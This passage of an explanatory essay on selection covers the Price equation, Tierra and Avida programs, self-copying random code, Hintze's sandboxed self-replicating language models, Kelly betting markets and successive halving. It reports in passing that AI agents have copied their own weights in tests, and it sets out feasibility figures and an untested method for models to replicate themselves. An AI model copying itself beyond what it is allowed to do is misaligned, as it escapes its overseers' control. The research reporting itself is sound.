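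Several earlier results follow from this. If copying is exact, the second term is zero. If z is also 1 for one strategy and 0 for all others, its average is that strategy's share, and the first term is the replicator equation's rule for discrete rounds. *The Price equation program* (2018) works through this case. If z is fitness, the covariance becomes a variance, which is why the average return in the ledger rose by the variance divided by the average. When a third of C's copies came out as A by mistake, selection raised the average return by 0.167 and the copying errors lowered it by 0.167.

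The equation holds for any population because it assumes so little, but this also means it can't predict much. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) acknowledges that the equation's most abstract form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. The covariance has to be recalculated each round. If f is the number of offspring each copy actually left, the covariance also includes luck, so measuring selection alone requires the expected number of offspring.

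### Correlated traits

A covariance doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the four cells also start growing at different times after the transfer, with head starts of 0, 1, 1 and 2 hours. Each hour adds one offspring, and size has no effect. The covariance between size and offspring is still 0.75, because the larger cells happen to start earlier. If the offspring inherit both traits, the average size rises just as it would if size were useful.

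Traits like these are called correlated traits, because they change together and selection on one also changes the other. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard method for studying them in 1983, and *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) lists their paper among the familiar statistical treatments of selection. They use multiple regression to estimate each trait's effect on fitness while holding the other measured traits fixed. For the four cells, this method assigns the whole effect to the head start and none to size. It can't account for a trait that nobody measured, so if a researcher recorded only size, selection would appear to favour size.

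Some correlations arise because one gene affects two traits. In bacteria that don't exchange genes, any two traits can also become linked because they occur in the same lineage. This happened in one of Lenski's populations, as reported in 2024. Its colonies had always been white on the laboratory's test plates, but at generation 80,000 one colony in about a hundred was red. By generation 80,500 around half were red, and by 80,767 all 54 were. A mutation had changed the colour, which makes no difference to growth in the flasks. Alexa Morton, who ran the daily transfers, concluded on the website where Barrick also posts that the colour had "hitchhiked" with at least one useful mutation in the same cells, which she hadn't yet identified. Drift is an unlikely explanation, because in a population of millions it would take far longer than 800 generations to spread a mutation from 1 percent of cells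 to all of them.

### What makes biology a special case

Mutations in bacteria arise whether or not they are needed. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposing them to a virus. If the virus caused resistance, each cell would have the same small chance of acquiring it, and the cultures would contain similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arose by chance beforehand, the numbers would vary widely, because a mutation in the first of ten doublings leaves 512 resistant cells out of 1,024, while one in the last doubling leaves a single cell. The numbers did vary widely, so the virus had selected cells that were already resistant.

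Selection works on deliberate changes as well as blind mutations, and well-aimed changes make useful variants less rare. The rate of blind mutation can also evolve. Half of Lenski's populations evolved to mutate much faster than their ancestor and gained fitness slightly faster as a result. Several later evolved lower mutation rates, because frequent mutation also produces more defective offspring.

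Organisms also mostly don't inherit what their parents acquired during life. Lenski describes some exceptions. Certain bacteria store pieces of a virus's DNA in their own genome, which protects them and their descendants from later infection, and culture lets people pass on what they have learned. Some methods of training AI models also use this kind of inheritance, which adds to the Price equation's second term. Selection continues as long as the copies differ.

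Inheritance can't be dropped in the same way, because selection without it can only sort what was there at the start, as in Godfrey-Smith's case of pure culling. Price still regarded selection as distinct from reproduction and heredity, and thought it could apply to collections of inanimate objects, according to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018).

Selection works with or without a breeder to set the rule, and nature has none. Laboratory experiments fall between breeding and natural selection. The researchers who made citrate the only carbon source changed what a cell had to do to succeed, but the cells' own growth determined which ones did.

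## Programs and small language models that copy themselves

Lenski's bacteria copy themselves, so nobody has to copy the successful ones. A computer program can do the same if it contains instructions for copying itself. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, built a system called Tierra to find out how such programs would evolve.

Tierra is a simulated computer with its own machine language. The real computer that runs it treats Tierra's programs as data, so they can't run outside Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives safety as one reason for this design, since an evolving program that ran on ordinary machines might be hard to eradicate.

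Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for about 60,000. The program could only copy itself. It found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory that long and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The new copy then received its own turns on the processor. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 copies filled 80 percent of the memory.

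At that point, a routine that Ray called the reaper began to free space. New programs join the back of a queue, and the reaper kills the program at the front. A program moves forward when it makes errors and back when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. Their memory goes to whichever program claims it next. The system creates variation by flipping random bits in memory, flipping more of them during copying, and occasionally executing an instruction slightly wrong.

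### How the programs became shorter

When Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time per turn, short programs had an advantage because they finished copying themselves sooner. The original program needed 839 steps to make its first copy. In one run described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, its descendants shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 steps. The shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6 in this 5.75-fold speedup, and the rest came from using fewer steps per instruction copied. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued.

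At the end of one very long run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the original copied one. This reduced the checking and jumping between passes. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling.

The trend towards short programs depended on how Ray divided the processor's time. When he made each program's turn proportional to its length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. Like the bookkeeper in the ledger, Ray wrote the rule that determined what kind of program would do well, but he didn't choose which programs would spread.

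### Parasites that nobody had specified

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Ray shows how a single flipped bit could produce one. The original program marks its end with a short pattern and marks the start of its copying routine, about halfway along, with a similar pattern. If a mutation turns the halfway pattern into the end pattern, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

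Such a program could not copy itself on its own. But Tierra lets programs read and run one another's code, though it prevents them from overwriting one another's memory. When the short program calls for a copying routine, the system searches nearby memory and may find a neighbour's. The parasite uses that routine to copy its own 45 instructions, and it outcompetes its 80-instruction host when conditions favour short programs.

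This advantage is frequency-dependent. When hosts become rare, most parasites have no copying routine within reach. Their failed calls count as errors, which move them towards the front of the reaper's queue. As the parasites die, the hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs then evolved that kept control of any parasite that used their copying routine and used its processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Later, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar neighbours, and programs of 27 instructions exploited them by intercepting the signals that passed between neighbours.

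Ray wrote that these interactions were "not programmed into the system". He contrasted Tierra with simulations in which a separate routine copies the programs and applies a standard of success fixed in advance. Ray specified neither parasites nor defences, but both depended on his decision to let programs run one another's code. They also depended on a machine language he had designed to tolerate mutation, since almost any random change breaks an ordinary program. Because his first design worked, he couldn't tell which of its features were essential.

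### Avida and rewards for chosen computations

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida, a similar system, in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves, and they compete for memory and processor time, as *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains. But in Avida the experimenter can also give extra processor time to programs that perform chosen computations, such as adding two numbers. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, these programs then copy themselves faster.

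*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* describes an experiment with 3,600 Avida programs in which each new copy replaced a program picked at random. A program's success therefore depended on how fast it reproduced, as in the Moran process.

Avida falls between breeding and open selection. The experimenter decides which computations earn a reward, but a program that performs all of them still leaves no descendants if it can't copy itself.

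In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* that populations of programs in Avida often evolved complex logic functions, which required many instructions to work together. These functions built on simpler ones that had evolved earlier, provided that the simpler ones also gave an advantage. No particular intermediate stage was essential. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, so the parents already had nearly all the necessary code. Selection couldn't have preserved that code for its future use, so it must have been useful already, or at least done little harm.

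### Self-copying code from random programs

Tierra and Avida start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether such a program could arise from random code. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares their result with Nils Barricelli's much earlier "numerical organisms", which also came to copy themselves through simple local rules, though no one designed them to.

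The 2024 experiment began with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. In their programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In every round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves. It never scored the programs, and their number stayed the same. A program that copied itself overwrote its partner, so the resource it gained was the partner's 64 bytes of memory.

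Self-copying programs took over in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and turning off random mutation made little difference. After 128 rounds, they had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few of these programs can have been present from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying code arose mainly because the programs rewrote themselves and each other.

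Researchers also planted a working self-copier among random programs, and it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs. A lone self-copier is vulnerable, much like a useful new mutation in a single bacterium. Half the time it is the second program in its pair, and the first program's code may destroy it before it runs.

Two of the same researchers later helped revise the conclusion about how self-copiers arise. The 2024 study had detected self-copiers by their takeover of the population. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test in *BFF* that can recognise a self-copier as soon as it appears, and counted how many programs they had to examine to find the first one.

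| Source of new programs | Programs examined, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting each other in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other helpful value counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

Random sampling was much faster than interaction once the bytes included enough instructions. When all values were equally likely, random sampling was about six times slower than interaction. The researchers used their knowledge of the language to choose the better mixtures, so the comparison doesn't show that random sampling without such knowledge always does as well. It does show that a self-copier can be found without interaction. Programs must still interact for a self-copier to spread, because programs that never meet can't overwrite each other. When Knierim and colleagues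 blocked interactions that combined pieces of code in new ways, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

In some programming languages, self-copiers seem to be too rare to find. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, was 60 bytes long. No self-copier arose by itself in billions of executions, though one that they inserted often took over quickly.

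### Why an exact copy of a language model can't evolve

Most of what a language model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with access to the file that holds them can copy the model, and AI agents have copied their own weights in other researchers' tests. Because a file copy is exact, a group of models made this way would resemble the ledger when all 300 copies play C. Selection could favor some copies over others only if they differed in something else they inherited, such as their system prompts.

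Arend Hintze, an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, looked for ways of copying that allow inherited errors. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), he mostly used tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. He confined them to a sandbox, where they couldn't access the network, start other processes or read one another's files.

In his first method, a model inherits a text that is both a program that trains a new model and the material the new model learns to reproduce. The new model writes out the text by choosing each character according to a probability, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which serve as the mutations.

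Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. All the others had fatal errors, because almost any change to the text breaks the program. To test whether harmless errors are inherited, he added a passage that the program ignores. One model misspelt a word in it. All 20 of its offspring repeated the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

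### What selection improved in Hintze's models

The original model already copied itself too well to show much improvement, so Hintze built a poor copier, with only about 5.5 percent exact copies among its offspring. He let its descendants compete in a population of 100. Every model received the same computing budget, B. It used an amount C for its own training and spent the rest on offspring, at a cost of R each, so a working model left

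(B − C) / R

offspring, rounded down. In trillions of operations, B was 40, R was 1 and C was 15.6 for the first model, which gives 24. Hintze drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, and those that didn't work wasted their places. A model could therefore leave more descendants by training more cheaply or by copying itself more accurately.

After 16 generations, an average of 92 percent of a working model's offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations that helped the model memorise its text, one by making it slightly larger and the other by making it learn faster. All 88 working models in the final generation had inherited both. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. Because the experiment followed a single population, it shows that selection can improve copying, but not how often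 it would.

In an earlier attempt, Hintze chose parents by how little training they used, which measured how fast they copied but not whether the copies worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What happened to the parts that selection ignored

Hintze also gave the models other content to carry, following three single lineages in which the better of the tested offspring replaced its parent at every step. One lineage carried a short story and another carried 100 facts, and both were selected only for accurate and efficient copying. The third carried a table of moves for a simple game, in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones, and was selected only for its game score.

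The third lineage went from 47.5 percent correct to a perfect score in 107 steps, about as fast as the same search without a language model. This improvement depended on a feature of Hintze's design that made the models vary the table of moves far more than the rest of their text.

Most features that didn't affect selection changed by drift. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Of the 100 facts, 26 had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, down from 100. In the game-playing lineage, a mutation that doubled the resources needed to make a copy persisted because resource use didn't affect selection there. Drift may not fully explain the changes to the story, since a shorter story reduced the resources needed for every later copy, and resource use did affect selection in that lineage.

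### Accurate copying against further evolution

The mutation rate in Hintze's population of poor copiers fell as the population improved, as had happened in several of Lenski's populations. Suppose that every model leaves 20 offspring, but one lineage copies itself perfectly while the other produces 14 exact copies and 6 with fatal errors. The ratio of perfect copiers to the others then grows by a factor of 20/14, or 1.43, each generation. If the perfect copiers start at 1 percent of the population, they reach half in about 13 generations. The others can keep up only if a mutation soon gives them at least 43 percent more offspring.

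The perfect copiers can't adapt if conditions change later, but selection responds only to how many offspring survive now. According to Hintze, the same conflict appeared in the mutation-rate experiment in Avida, where selection lowered mutation rates even when higher ones would have helped the population adapt in the long run.

In living things, drift and the resources that accurate copying takes keep mutation from disappearing completely. Mutation also persisted in Ray's programs, because the system imposed it on all of them. He found that they became efficient fastest when mutation affected about one program in four per generation. When it affected half of them or more, the population often died out.

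Hintze's second method gives the models control over their own mutation. A model inherits weights and writes a program that copies them with small random changes, so new models don't have to be trained. He ran 400 populations of 100 models on the block game for up to 5,000 generations, with four different mutation rates. The first models scored 50 percent, and working models improved on average only to between 57 and 60 percent.

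The random changes affected the copying program as well as the table of moves, and the program made up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters that each model wrote. Most mutations that altered the text therefore altered the program. At the highest mutation rate, harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them, and most populations died out. In 12 other populations, a mutation disabled the instruction that made the random changes. Those models then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero in 80 further populations, and all of them died out.

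### The cost of reproduction by teaching

The tiny models had learned little beyond their own text. To test whether a more capable model could pass on what it had learned, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B as the parent. It is one of the smallest pre-trained language models, with about 0.6 billion weights. The parent generated a large body of text, and a new model learned from it. Hintze first had to train the parent to produce a self-copying text, which it also passed on.

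Producing one offspring with 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of teaching took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, costing $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. The offspring reproduced the inherited text almost exactly, but on standard tests of knowledge and ability it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing.

Hintze estimates that an offspring taught with 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows and take 10 to 16 days to produce. A population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. More teaching might never close the gap. His best estimate is that offspring would level off after recovering 41 percent of the parent's advantage on the tests, but a straight line with no ceiling fits the measurements equally well. He expects further losses in each later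 generation.

Hintze concludes that reproduction by teaching is currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically, though cheaper hardware and better algorithms could change that. Models cheap enough to copy this way can't yet write the self-copying text themselves. The smallest model that did so in his tests had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. He sees a nearer risk in tiny models, because they are cheap to evolve for a narrow purpose, such as exploiting a security weakness.

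He did not test a method in which a model would copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of texts that the copy also inherits and changes. The weights would preserve what the parent had learned, while changes to the texts would supply new variation. Each copy would require one round of further training, which takes much less computation than training a model from scratch.

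## Bettors and traders: wealth that moves from losers to winners

Hintze's models had to produce new models before a good variant could spread. In a betting market, a successful strategy can spread without any new bettors, because those who follow it win other people's money and bet it the same way. The copies here are units of money, and a strategy's share of the population is the fraction of all the money it controls.

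Suppose two bettors with $50 each bet repeatedly on a coin. One believes the probability of heads is 0.8, and the other believes it is 0.5. Before each toss, each bettor stakes all their money, divided between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The 0.8 bettor puts $40 on heads and $10 on tails, and the 0.5 bettor puts $25 on each. If the coin lands heads, they split the $100 in proportion to their stakes on heads. The 0.8 bettor receives 40/65 of it, or $61.54, and the 0.5 bettor receives $38.46.

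This is a form of Kelly betting, named after J. L. Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the more familiar form, in which a bettor backs only one side and keeps the rest of the money. At these odds the 0.8 bettor would stake $21.43 on heads and still end up with $61.54.

### How the shares change

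A ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads costs 65 cents here, because $65 buys a claim to $100. In general, a bettor who has a share w of all the money and gives heads a probability p spends wp on heads. The price of heads, P, is the sum of these amounts over all bettors, which makes it their average belief weighted by wealth. The bettor's wp buys wp/P tickets, so the new share after heads is

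w′ = w · p / P

After tails, 1 − p and 1 − P take the place of p and P. A run of heads has this effect:

| Heads in a row | 0.8 bettor's share | 0.5 bettor's share | Price of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 28.1% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 0.74 |

The market's forecast has risen from 0.65 to 0.74, although both bettors believe exactly what they believed at the start.

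The same numbers describe an onlooker with no money at stake who initially thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the outcome, then divides by the overall probability of the outcome. After one head, the onlooker gives the 0.8 hypothesis a probability of 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or 61.5 percent. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that Kelly bettors always redistribute wealth in this way, and *A simple evolutionary game with feedback between perception and reality* (2007) had already made the same point for bettors who share out a common pool.

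Bayes' rule also has the same form as the discrete-time replicator equation. Harper (2009) matches the two term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009) independently found the same correspondence in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*.

| Betting market | Bayes' rule | Replicator rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor's share of wealth | Probability of a hypothesis beforehand | Strategy's share of the population |
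| Probability the bettor gave the outcome | Probability the hypothesis gave the evidence | Strategy's fitness |
| Price of the outcome | Overall probability of the evidence | Average fitness |
| Bettor's new share | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | Strategy's new share |

Harper treats Bayes' rule as the special case of the replicator rule in which a strategy's fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population. This market fits that case. A head multiplies the 0.8 bettor's wealth relative to the 0.5 bettor's by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, whoever else is betting, whereas the hawks' advantage depends on how common they are. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) adds that the match between the two rules covers only selection without mutation in infinite populations, and cautions that many systems follow the replicator equation without performing Bayesian inference.

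### How well the market learns

The market can't do much worse than its best bettor. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the probability the market gives to a whole series of outcomes is at least any one bettor's probability multiplied by that bettor's starting share of the money. Otherwise the bettor would end up with more than 100% of the money. The two-bettor market gave three heads in a row a probability of 0.32, which is more than the guaranteed half of the 0.8 bettor's 0.51. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

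They also simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and fixed, randomly drawn beliefs about the chance of heads. After 15 tosses with 10 heads, bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds held most of the wealth. Over 150 tosses of a fair coin, the price followed the observed frequency of heads very closely.

The price can only settle on a belief that somebody holds. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, the 0.5 bettor eventually gets nearly all the money and the price settles at 0.5. The 0.8 bettor wins only if the true chance is above about 0.66. The measure that decides this is relative entropy. For a true chance q and a belief p, it is

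I = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The relative entropy between the true probability q and a bettor's belief is zero if the belief is correct and grows as the belief gets worse. When q is 0.6, it is 0.02 for the 0.5 bettor and 0.10 for the 0.8 bettor. The bettor with the lower figure wins because the difference between the two figures is the average rate at which the logarithm of their wealth ratio changes.

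A market whose wealth is concentrated can also be slow to respond when conditions change. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the 0.5 bettor would have less than a millionth of a dollar. If the coin then became fair, that bettor would need about 86 more tosses to recover half the money. In a market that deals in whole cents, the bettor would already be bankrupt. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the market price. In their simulation, fractional betting spread wealth more evenly and made the price respond more to recent tosses.

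### Why the average return misleads

Kelly bettors maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A strategy that multiplies wealth by 3 or by 0.2 with equal chance has an average multiplier of 1.6. But one good round and one bad round together multiply wealth by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the geometric mean is √0.6, or about 0.77, per round. Because good and bad rounds occur about equally often in the long run, the strategy shrinks wealth by about 23 percent a round and loses to one that steadily multiplies it by 1.1.

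| After 20 rounds, starting with $1 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Risky strategy, average over all possible runs | $12,089 |
| Risky strategy, ten good rounds and ten bad | $0.006 |
| Steady strategy | $6.73 |

More than a quarter of that average comes from the roughly one-in-a-million chance of 20 good rounds in a row. The risky strategy beats the steady one about 13 percent of the time after 20 rounds and 0.6 percent after 100.

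The gamble is still worth taking in moderation. Someone who stakes 37.5 percent of their wealth on it each round and keeps the rest in cash multiplies their wealth by 1.75 or 0.7, a geometric mean of 1.107, which is slightly better than the steady strategy. A similar calculation leads to betting in proportion to belief. If a bettor puts a fraction a of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, the expected logarithm of their wealth is p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a), plus a term that depends only on prices. This is largest when a equals p. The 0.8 bettor would maximise expected profit by putting everything on heads, but would then lose it all on the first tail.

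The gap between average and typical growth led to a dispute about "noise traders", who trade on irrelevant signals. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that they take more risk and so earn more on average. Most of them fail, but a lucky few could do so well that the group's share of wealth rises. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that this can happen only with infinitely many traders. Suppose 1,000 people each follow the risky strategy with separate coins. To match the steady strategy after 1,000 rounds, at least one of them must have 630 or more good rounds, and the chance that anyone does is less than one in ten trillion. The group could grow at close to the average rate if its members pooled and equally divided their winnings after every round.

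### The claim that markets weed out poor strategies

Economists have long used arguments like these to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Critics objected that managers lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that motives and foresight don't matter, because only firms that make profits survive. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. If the stations moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change, although no traveller had changed course.

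Alchian claimed only that survivors do better than their actual competitors. In the ledger, C takes over because it returns 1.5 when B returns 1.0, and it would do so even if an untried strategy could return 2. Alchian also warned against inferring skill from survival. In an example he takes from the mathematician Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have been ahead the whole time by luck alone.

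Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business which happens to act as a profit maximiser would prosper and expand, while others would lose resources and need outside money to continue. He concluded that economists could assume that firms maximise profits. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection justifies the assumption, economists should model selection itself. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter did so in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The firms in their model keep their routines while these are profitable enough, search for new ones when they aren't, and use their profits to expand.

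According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner questioned in 1999 whether even profit maximisers survive. In their model, firms that maximise the expected value of their future dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow certain other rules may survive forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that didn't maximise profits.

### When accurate traders survive

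Lawrence Blume and David Easley coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets move wealth towards rational decision-makers. For financial markets, it usually means that traders with accurate beliefs drive out the rest and prices become correct. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010), they find that the hypothesis holds if traders are equally patient, total consumption is bounded and markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome separately.

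Patience matters because traders also spend some of their wealth. Suppose the coin is fair, so the 0.5 bettor is right. One head and one tail together multiply the 0.8 bettor's wealth relative to the 0.5 bettor's by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, an average factor of 0.8 per round. If the 0.8 bettor saves 90 percent of their wealth each round and the 0.5 bettor saves 70 percent, this multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, per round. The combined factor is about 1.03 per round, so the bettor with the wrong belief eventually holds nearly all the wealth and the price of heads approaches 0.8.

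Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index, which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. The discount factor measures patience, and for Kelly bettors it equals the fraction saved. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in complete markets. Their 1992 work reached a different result because it fixed everyone's savings rate. Under that assumption, whoever invests most like a Kelly bettor does best, and a trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose everything.

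Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example of selection failing in an incomplete market. Two equally patient traders can buy only one asset. It doubles their money every period, and one of them knows this. The other expects it to triple and saves more as a result. The accurate trader has half their combined wealth in the first period, about 16 percent in the fifth and 2.5 percent in the tenth. Selection fails because the accurate trader cannot bet against the optimist. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but this reason is general. In a more complicated version, adding an asset that allows such bets makes the optimist vanish.

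In *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, Coury and Sciubba (2009) extend this to a large class of incomplete markets. When there are fewer assets than possible outcomes, a trader could make the same trades under many different beliefs. Those beliefs would then produce the same gains and losses, so the market can't select the true one. They also construct cases in which a trader with wrong beliefs survives and influences prices despite being more impatient than a trader with accurate beliefs.

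Later work reaches different conclusions about how far the hypothesis extends, even in complete markets. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms it for traders who differ in many ways and learn by different rules. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) places few restrictions on beliefs or preferences, and finds that the hypothesis holds if either total resources or traders' relative aversion to risk is bounded, but not much more widely. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2017) concludes that the hypothesis "fails generically" once preferences can separate the attitude to risk from the willingness to postpone consumption. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what traders want. Together they make it unsafe to infer accurate beliefs from a trader's survival.

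Traders also imitate one another, in addition to gaining and losing wealth. Blume and Easley leave imitation out because they expect wealth to move between traders faster than ideas spread in well-developed financial markets, though not in slow ones such as housing. They doubt that the replicator equation describes imitation among traders except in special cases. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) nevertheless uses the equation. In its model, less rational traders may persist or disappear, depending on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns and on the frictions each type faces.

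### Traders who learn

The bettors so far have had fixed beliefs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) lets traders learn and compares them by their regret. A trader's regret is how far the logarithm of their wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of bets, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. The difference between two traders' regrets exactly equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. A trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant.

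This standard is demanding. Suppose one trader uses Bayes' rule on a short list of possible probabilities that includes the true one, while another estimates the probability from the tosses alone. Both end up with nearly perfect forecasts. But if the second trader's regret exceeds the first's by half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, its wealth relative to the first's falls to a hundredth of its starting value after 10,000 rounds and keeps falling.

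The trader with the list does badly if the truth isn't on it. If the list contains only 0.5 and 0.8 and the coin's true chance is 0.6, that trader settles on 0.5 and keeps falling behind a well-informed competitor by about 2 percent a round. The trader who estimates the chance from the tosses falls behind that competitor by less and less, and so ends up ahead of the trader with the list. Easley and colleagues show that any error in the list, however small, eventually has this effect.

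They also show that ordinary Bayesian learners can adapt very slowly when the true probability changes, because the hypothesis that is now correct may have almost no weight left, just as the market had left the 0.5 bettor with almost no wealth. Their remedy keeps a small weight on every hypothesis, however badly it has done. Mutation has a similar effect in a population when it keeps reintroducing strategies that selection has made rare.

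### Luck and concentration in real markets

The long-run results require many bets, but an election happens once. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined who made money betting on the 2024 US presidential election. In postal areas that voted less than 40 percent Republican, 33.7 percent of traders finished with a profit, compared with 50.6 percent in areas that voted more than 60 percent Republican. Profit followed an area's shift towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, because the traders who had bought Trump contracts lived in the areas that shifted. If traders in Republican areas were better forecasters, an area's vote in 2020 should also have predicted profit, but it did not.

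Wealth in such markets is also very unequal. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analysed more than 3.1 million accounts on Polymarket, an online prediction market, and found that the top 1 percent accounted for 79.2 percent of participating capital. A price weighted by wealth therefore mostly reflects the beliefs of those accounts' owners. Some of their money may come from accurate past bets, but traders can also bring in money earned elsewhere. According to the study, a willingness to risk money doesn't show that someone has better information.

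## Training runs that overwrite their weakest members

Machine learning researchers use procedures to move computing power from unpromising training runs to promising ones, whereas money in a betting market moves to successful bettors without anyone directing it. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. The result depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Good settings are hard to guess, so researchers usually try many.

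### Successive halving

Training every candidate to the end would spend most of the computing power on bad settings. Successive halving instead gives each candidate a small budget, drops the worse half and doubles the budget of the rest. With 16 candidates and 16 units of computing per round, it takes four rounds to reach one winner:

| Round | Candidates | Units each | Total per candidate so far |
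|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The winner has received 15 of the 64 units, whereas equal shares would have given it 4. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) compared the two approaches on several learning problems. In one, with 100 combinations of settings, successive halving reached the same low error in less than a tenth of the time.

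It can also discard the best candidate. Suppose one candidate scores 100t/(t + 5) after t units of training, and the other fifteen all score about 70t/(t + 1). After one unit, the first candidate has about 17 points and the others have about 35, so it is eliminated. The eventual winner scores about 66 after 15 units, but the first candidate would have scored 75 with the same training. Dividing the 64 units equally wouldn't have identified it either, because each candidate would get only four units and the first moves ahead only after more than eight. Training all sixteen for nine units each would have been enough, but would have taken 144 units.

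Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that this problem has no general solution, because unless researchers know how quickly scores settle, they can never rule out that a poor candidate would eventually win. They prove that successive halving finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough, but the budget required depends on that same unknown speed.

Successive halving is a case of pure culling. It copies nothing, so it can only find the best of the candidates it started with.

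### Population based training

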